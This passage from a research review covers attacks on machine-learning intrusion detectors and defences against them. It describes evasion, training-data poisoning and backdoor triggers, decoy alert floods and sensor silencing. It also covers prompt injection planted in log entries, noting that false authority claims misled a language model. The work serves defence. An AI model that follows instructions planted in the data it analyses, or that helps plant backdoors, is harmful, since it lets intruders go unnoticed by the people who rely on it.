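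Retraining on copies of the data with random noise added is simpler, because it doesn't require designing an attack first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *BARS* on ACID, a neural network that classifies flows. The table shows how often altered password-guessing flows escaped detection.

| Method of evasion | No defence | Ordinary noise | Noise fitted by BARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 31% | 11% | 20% |
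| Changes that follow the gradient | 100% | 48% | 40% |
| Changes from a trained attack network | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The defence more than halved the success rate of one attack but barely affected the strongest one. These attacks altered rows of features rather than packets, so all their success rates may be higher than a real attacker would achieve. The defence can also improve detection on ordinary traffic. After the drift detector *CADE* was retrained with BARS noise, its false positive rate fell from 3.5% to 1.9% and it missed no more attacks than before.

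A defender can also rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) chooses features partly for their resistance to evasion, and measures how quickly performance falls as the attacker makes larger changes. On a network, good candidates are the server's replies and the pattern of who connects to whom, which Michel and colleagues found to be stable over time. But an attacker can slow a port scan to a few machines a day, so monitoring that pattern does not guarantee detection. Ignoring packet sizes and timing would also discard evidence that helps catch careless attackers.

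Ensembles combine several detectors so that a disguise that evades one may be caught by another. *Omni* (2020) combines models unlike the one the attacker expects, but it explicitly leaves out attackers who adapt to this defence. Goyal and colleagues adapted their attacks to provenance detectors and found that a disguise made for one often failed against another, but a combination of two disguises evaded StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together. Ensembles may also raise more false alarms. If each of three detectors independently flags 1% of harmless events and any one of them can raise an alert, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%.

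### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee, usually through randomised smoothing. The detector classifies many copies of a flow with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. If that answer has a probability of at least *p* and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, no change smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature.

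Li uses 200 noisy copies, with σ = 0.25 and features scaled from 0 to 1. Even if all 200 get the same answer, Li can conclude only that *p* is at least 0.966, because the confidence level is strict. The radius *R* is then 0.25 × 1.82, or about 0.46. This covers changing all 14 features that the attacker directly controls in CICIDS2018 at once, each by 12% of its range. However, a TCP flag is either 0 or 1, so switching a single flag is a change of 1 and falls outside the guarantee. Changes to features that the attacker controls only indirectly also fall outside it, because Li adds no noise to those features.

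Most of Li's language-model detectors were too unstable for smoothing at first, and correctly classified only 14% to 57% of flows with a certificate. Training with noise raised that share to between 68% and 100% on two datasets. On a third, the same training gave at most 24%, and reaching 69% to 76% required more noisy copies. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since each flow needs hundreds of calls to a language model.

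BARS adjusts the noise to each feature, which gives larger guaranteed regions than ordinary smoothing. It uses 10,000 noisy copies of each flow, and its reported times imply that it can process about 290 flows a second for ACID on one graphics card. By comparison, Wang's cloud system, described earlier, received an average of 150,000 records a second. BARS can't certify models that take sequences or graphs as input, so it doesn't help with LSTMs or provenance detectors. For *Kitsune*, the alert threshold with the best F1 did not give a large enough radius, so operators have to balance ordinary detection performance against the size of the guaranteed region.

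The limits of the guarantee explain why retraining with BARS noise stopped so few attacks in the table above. Before retraining, the average certified radius for password-guessing flows was 0.15 per feature, but the attacks could change every feature by up to 0.2 and so leave the certified region. Liu, Zhao and colleagues likewise report that NetMasquerade evaded a certified method. The mathematics can still be correct, but the certified region was too small to stop the attacker.

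A certificate also applies to the detector's answer whether that answer is right or wrong. Image researchers have altered pictures so that they receive a wrong label with a large certified radius. A similar attack might defeat another use of BARS, which is to flag flows with a small radius as possible evasion. In one test, this method caught every altered botnet flow with a precision of about 95%, but the attack wasn't designed to produce a large radius.

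*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against the changes an attacker would make to traffic: padding packets, delaying them and inserting dummy ones. It reports stronger guarantees than BARS across six models, with very little loss in performance on unaltered traffic. It also pairs the certified model with an anomaly detector. The guarantee covers small changes, and the detector is meant to catch large ones because they make the traffic look unusual. This is the most promising of these defences, but attacks such as NetMasquerade are designed to make large changes while closely imitating normal traffic.

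### Do real attackers do this?

Apruzzese and colleagues have argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a single attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical on networks, because outsiders can't see a detector's weights and usually can't query it. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against these attacks bring little benefit. Simple changes made without access to the detector are a more practical threat.

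The argument is convincing about gradients but less so about evasion in general. NetMasquerade uses no gradients from the detector it attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of a malware detector in commercial use, points out that an attacker could replace the gradient with trial and error. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence, because a successful evasion raises no alert to investigate.

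AI agents that carry out intrusions could make trial and error much easier, because they can keep trying variations and reading the responses after a person might have given up. An agent still needs some sign of whether it has escaped detection, and each failed attempt may expose it. There is little evidence that attackers already use AI in this way. The Hacker News (2026) describes attackers equipped with AI who pose as trusted users and hide among legitimate processes, and reports that 81% of attacks use no malware. Attackers can use these methods without knowing that a neural network is monitoring them, so their use isn't evidence that anyone is searching for a particular model's weak points.

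Most organisations mainly need to plan for attackers who imitate ordinary work. An intruder who logs in during office hours with a stolen password and uses approved software makes several of the features a detector measures look more normal at once, without calculating anything. Defences against tiny, calculated changes do little to stop this. An organisation whose detector blocks traffic automatically has more reason to worry about attacks like NetMasquerade, because the attacker can learn from each blocked connection.

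### What happens to the score and the forecast

An attack that evades the detector also misleads every later stage that depends on the detector's output. An agent that investigates alerts receives no alert for the attack, and the situation score omits it. *Anticipated Network Surveillance* (2023) describes a network score that is a weighted sum of its hosts' scores, so a missed attack on the file server lowers the total by that server's full weight. Alavizadeh and colleagues describe scores that add up the effects of recognised attack paths, so an unrecognised path adds nothing.

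The score can even fall below its normal level during an attack. Suppose a window of 40 records in LSTM-DT is half exploits and half normal traffic. Each exploit contributes 0.459 and each normal record about 0.09, so the score, their average, is 0.27. If the attacker disguises the exploits so well that the model classifies them as normal, with an attack probability of only 0.1, each exploit contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the score falls to 0.06. The network then appears safer than it does with no attack, when the score is 0.09, because each disguised exploit contributes less than a normal record.

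When an attack evades detection, a forecaster learns from the wrong score. In the six-day series used earlier, the score jumped from 0.33 to 0.50 on the fifth day. If the attack behind that jump had gone undetected, the fifth score might have been 0.32. Researchers checking a forecast that repeated the previous day's value against that wrong score would have measured an error of only 0.01 instead of 0.17, even though the forecast was most misleading that day.

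Nobody appears to have measured these effects. The evasion experiments above test only the detector, and research on misleading forecasters uses other kinds of data. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) studies an attacker who sends fake connections to a website to distort an advertiser's forecast of its traffic. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) considers an attacker who maximises a deep forecaster's error without setting off more alarms than usual. Both suggest that forecasts are worth attacking, but neither involves a situation score.

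The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a recording with known attacks, replace some of them with versions that evade the detector, and calculate the score and forecast for the original and altered recordings. Scores that include facts from outside the detector, such as the number of unpatched servers, should change less. Those facts would not reveal the intruder, but they would keep a disguised attack from making the network look safer than it was the day before.

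## What happens when an attacker controls the data?

Evasion disguises one attack but leaves the detector unchanged. An attacker can do more lasting damage by tampering with the data that a situational awareness system learns from or takes as input, including its training examples, alerts and logs. Some kinds of tampering require access that few outsiders have, but others require almost none. For example, anyone can add text to a web server's log by sending the server a request.

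### Poisoned training data

The crudest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training examples so that the model learns, for instance, to treat attacks as harmless. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, flipped labels in three datasets from connected devices, which cut accuracy by up to 40%. Accuracy fell most for a deep network and logistic regression, and less for models built from many decision trees. But Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, had to change 15% to 80% of the labels before a detector missed every attack. A security team would probably notice such a large drop in performance in a routine test.

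A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the examples labelled harmless, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It still classifies other traffic correctly, so tests on clean data look normal, but attacks that carry the trigger get through. The table compares experiments in which the attacker had different kinds of access, including those in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) and *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023).

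| Study | What the attacker can change | Share of training data altered | Attacks with the trigger that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelter and colleagues | Values in the table of flows | 0.001% | 28% |
| Spelter and colleagues | Values in the table of flows | 0.005% | 100% |
| Chathoth and Lee | Harmless traffic, usually from one device | 2% | 72% to 98% in 11 of 12 tests |
| Severi and colleagues | Extra connections from software they control | 0.1% | Up to 70% |

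Spelter and colleagues say in their abstract that poisoning 0.001% of flows is enough for a high success rate. In their table, which gives figures for password guessing, a reliable backdoor needed 0.005%, which is still only 50 flows per million. Triggers that combined two features often worked with less. But an attacker who can edit the defender's flow records has either already broken into the defender's systems or supplied the dataset.

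Severi and colleagues assume a more realistic attacker, who can't change labels or remove traffic and can only make extra connections from a computer on the monitored network. The attacker first estimates which eight features most influence the detector, then finds a short run of real connections that gives those features unusually high values. The attacker plants the trigger by repeating that run amid harmless traffic. With 0.1% of the data altered, up to 70% of triggered attacks got past boosted decision trees, though a neural network was generally more resistant. The attacker does need some labelled traffic similar to the victim's.

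### Can defenders find a backdoor?

Spelter and colleagues look for backdoors by training a second network on a small set of trusted data. They then compare how easily changing each feature makes the two networks classify an attack as harmless. When the trigger was in the flow's duration, that feature had a suspiciousness score of 1.07, and the next highest score was 0.67. In another test, the feature with the trigger ranked second, so an analyst would have to check several candidates.

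They also removed the units of the network that responded to the trigger and briefly retrained the rest on clean data. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels, but left it at 26% at the fifth. Both methods need data that the defender knows is clean.

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) groups flows by the features that led the network to classify them as harmless. This put 3,233 of the 3,236 flows with the trigger in their own group. The trigger was a packet counter set to 66, and normal values ran from 62 to 64, so a simple range check would also have found it. Chathoth and Lee built their triggers from ordinary-looking packets, which a related grouping method failed to separate from harmless traffic, so filtering data works best against attackers whose triggers stand out from normal traffic.

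### Retraining and the slow shift of "normal"

A detector that never retrains can't learn from poisoned traffic after its release, but concept drift makes it outdated. Retraining on recent traffic updates what the detector treats as normal, but an intruder on the network produces some of that traffic. Analysts can't check all of it, so a natural shortcut is to retrain on whatever raised no alert. An attacker can then get malicious traffic into the training data by keeping it just below the alert threshold.

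The adaptive threshold in the earlier example was 0.16, the mean error of 0.10 plus three standard deviations of 0.02 each. If the mean gradually rises to 0.14 and the standard deviation stays the same, the threshold becomes 0.20, and a flow with an error of 0.18 no longer raises an alert.

The attacker may not need to move the mean that far, because unusual records also increase the standard deviation. Suppose one record in ten comes from the attacker and has an error of 0.15. The mean rises only to 0.105, but the standard deviation rises to 0.024 and the threshold to about 0.18. If the attacker uses errors of 0.17 in the second round and 0.19 in the third, each just under the current threshold, the threshold passes 0.20 after the third round.

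The amount of past data the detector keeps also matters. If it averages all past records, each new one has less influence than the last, but if it averages only the latest 1,000, each new record counts for a thousandth and the attacker's influence never fades. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analysed the case of limited data mathematically, because working systems often limit how much they keep. *BEBP* (2018) applied slow poisoning to intrusion detectors by adding records that the current model only just classifies as normal. After several rounds of retraining, the detectors caught significantly fewer attacks.

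But slow poisoning doesn't always work. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested it on an autoencoder that monitored a water treatment plant. Their attacker knew the model's weights and retraining schedule, and falsified sensor readings a little more before each retraining. This succeeded on some simple artificial signals but failed for all ten attacks on the plant. This may be partly because the plant's readings depend on one another, so a false water level stops matching the measured flow. Network traffic doesn't have these physical constraints and may be easier to poison.

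Retraining on unusual samples can also let attackers influence the classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a malware classifier whose operators add the most unusual new files to its training data. Attackers can get their own files into that data through public sharing platforms, even if the operators label every file correctly.

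In one test, a small change to malware fooled a classifier trained on clean data 77.7% of the time. After 1,000 poisoned files entered the training data, the same kind of change worked 85.5% of the time, so poisoning added only about eight percentage points. The malware also had to evade a separate drift detector, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made this less successful. To reconstruct the poisoned files, the detector's autoencoder had to distinguish them, which pushed files with the trigger away from the normal ones.

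Some systems store old examples and mix them into every update so that the network doesn't forget earlier attacks. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, assumed that an attacker could edit this store, which held 1% of the flows of each type. Giving every stored flow a wrong label cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as the 0.52% scored by a network with no store. The test was unusually harsh because harmless traffic appeared only in the first round of training. When it appeared in every round, a network with no store was still 77% accurate.

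A backdoor in the same store was much harder to notice because accuracy stayed above 97%. In six of nine measurements, 95% to 100% of triggered attacks got through. The other three measurements were above 100%, which is impossible, and Ariffin and colleagues attribute this to how they counted.

Defenders can limit how far a threshold moves in each update, but this only slows a patient attacker. They are safer if they also keep the original baseline and have someone investigate when the total change becomes large, such as a rise from 0.16 to 0.20. The cause may still be ordinary growth in traffic. Drift alarms don't show whether an attacker is responsible either, since *Online AutoML* (2026) found that very few of them coincided with poisoning.

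### Floods of decoy alerts

An attacker can also overwhelm the people who read a detector's alerts. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes how this works against detectors that match traffic with known attack patterns. The attacker sends harmless packets that fit the patterns. By the early 2000s, tools could read the public rules of the Snort detector and generate such packets automatically. The attacker needs no access to the defender's systems.

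A flood of decoy alerts may exceed what the sensor can send, so it loses some alerts or stops working. Even if every alert arrives, analysts may not find the real one in time. If 10,000 decoys and one genuine alert arrive in random order, and each takes a minute to check, an analyst would need about 83 hours on average to reach the genuine one. The decoys can also raise a situation score that counts attacks, which makes the score useless for spotting the real intrusion.

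Merging repeated alerts helps, but an attacker may be able to exploit the merging rule. For example, Wang's cloud system reduces the weight of repeated alarms each hour if they have the same type and source. After a day of harmless probes, the weight would fall to about 9%, and the system might file the alarm for a real attack from that address without showing it to anyone.

*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes using an attack graph to decide which alerts to keep during a flood. The system would pass on any alert that could be a step on a route to the file server and delay unrelated ones. This is a better rule than dropping alerts at random, though an attacker who knows the network could send decoys that follow the same route.

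### Deleted logs and silenced sensors

An intruder with full control of a computer can often delete or rewrite its logs. Investigators rely on these records to reconstruct attacks and find their causes (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*). In the web-server attack described earlier, the intruder would only have to delete the two events in which the server wrote and then started the "updater" program. The provenance graph would still connect the updater to the login service, but no path would lead back to the web server, and the security team might leave the original entry point open.

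Append-only logs make such changes detectable. The logging program calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous fingerprint, so changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder could recalculate them all, so another machine must regularly save a copy of the latest one. The intruder can still delete entries written since the last copy without being detected. A digital signature shows which machine wrote an entry, but an intruder who controls that machine can sign false entries.

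*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that these methods can't reveal an event that the program never recorded. For a system that approves the actions of AI agents, its solution is to approve nothing until the record is safely stored. That works for software that needs approval to act, but not for an intruder's malware, which can act without it.

An intruder may find it easier to stop the recording altogether. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) reports that attackers already shut down the security sensors on individual computers, suspend them or cut their connection to the server, and that criminals sell tools that automate this.

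A sensor that sends no alerts can make a network look quiet, and a score based on alerts may fall. The sensor also leaves gaps in the logs, and an AI agent whose searches find nothing may close a genuine alert, as happened in Tsegai and colleagues' test.

The simplest defence is to alert the team when a sensor stops reporting. For example, a sensor can send a short message every minute, and the server can warn the team when three in a row are missing. An intruder might let those messages through and block everything else. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the events a program sends with those that arrive. If a computer reports sending 12,000 events and the server received 9,000, then 3,000 were lost or removed. An intruder who controls the sensor can also falsify its count, so the team needs another sensor elsewhere, such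 as a flow recorder on the router.

### Instructions planted in logs

Language-model agents read logs, and outsiders can choose some of the text in them. The log entry for a failed login may include whatever username the visitor typed, and a web server records the address the visitor requested. If that text contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of treating it as evidence. Researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker only has to send traffic that the system logs, which makes this one of the most realistic attacks in this section.

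In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested four kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The planted text counted as successful if the model called a malicious entry harmless, left the attack out of its summary or recommended doing nothing. Each combination of text type, task and defence was tested on 120 malicious entries.

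| Task | Average success, no defence | Average success, restricted answers | Best attack, no defence | Best attack, restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 21% | 12% | 68% | 33% |
| Summarise | 38% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 8% | 39% | 20% |

The average success rates, 26.6% without a defence and 11.8% with the best one, understate the danger because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. A real attacker would choose one that did. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority often did. Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. Most of the misleading summaries didn't explicitly call the attack harmless, so a filter that checks only for that claim would miss them.

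The logs were synthetic, and newer models may resist such attacks better. But the attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the results, and the model had no tools to misuse. An agent with tools can do more damage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises tests in which planted records led agents that manage computer systems to compromise those systems.

One defence is to separate data from instructions. Pandey and Bhujang marked every log field and told the model that its contents were untrusted, which cut the attacks' average success rate to 17.3%. Also filtering out suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%, while restricting the model to a few fixed answers instead of filtering lowered it to 11.8%. But a model misled by the planted text can still pick the wrong answer from a short list. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests with a better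 result, in which cleaning the records according to their expected structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. A sentence can be kept out of a field that should hold a number, for instance, but usernames and web addresses are harder to restrict in this way.

Pandey and Bhujang also recommend human review of important decisions. Requiring approval before an agent disconnects a machine or deletes an account limits what planted text can make it do. But attackers usually want the agent to do nothing, and closing an alert may not require approval. The agent's wrong verdict can also mislead the reviewer, as Bono's trial showed, so reviewers should see the original records before its summary.

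### Does combining many sources help?

Combining sources helps when the attacker can't control them all and the system doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Suppose three detectors each give an attack a probability of 0.8. The logistic formula from Wang's system, with the made-up weights used earlier (−4, then 3 for each detector), combines these into 0.96. If an attacker makes one detector report 0, the result falls to 0.69, which is still high enough to investigate. But if training has given that detector a weight of 6 and the other two a weight of 1 each, the same manipulation lowers the result from 0.92 to 0.08.

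Evidence theory can be even more fragile. If one sensor assigns all its belief to "harmless", Dempster's rule gives "attack" a combined belief of zero, however many other sensors report one. Designers can prevent this by making every sensor leave some belief uncommitted. They can also give less weight to a sensor that conflicts with the rest, but sometimes that sensor is the only one that has detected the intruder.

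Tests in other fields confirm that adding sources doesn't automatically make a system safer. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found that corrupting one source could make standard neural networks give wrong answers, even when the other sources were clean and sufficient for the right one. Under such an attack, a network with three sources didn't always do better than a network with one. Training the network to detect which source was inconsistent with the others made it more robust. Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*, likewise use what different sensors have in common to detect damaged ones, but an attacker, unlike a damaged sensor, tries to make the false data look plausible.

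Sources also need to be independent in practice. If ten detectors read the same log server, an intruder who controls that server can falsify the data for all ten. The router's flow records and the login server's log are a better pair, because an intruder on the employee's computer controls neither. If the computer's own log is empty at 3 a.m. but the router recorded a connection from it to the file server, the contradiction is a reason to investigate. A system that averages the two sources into one score may hide that contradiction.
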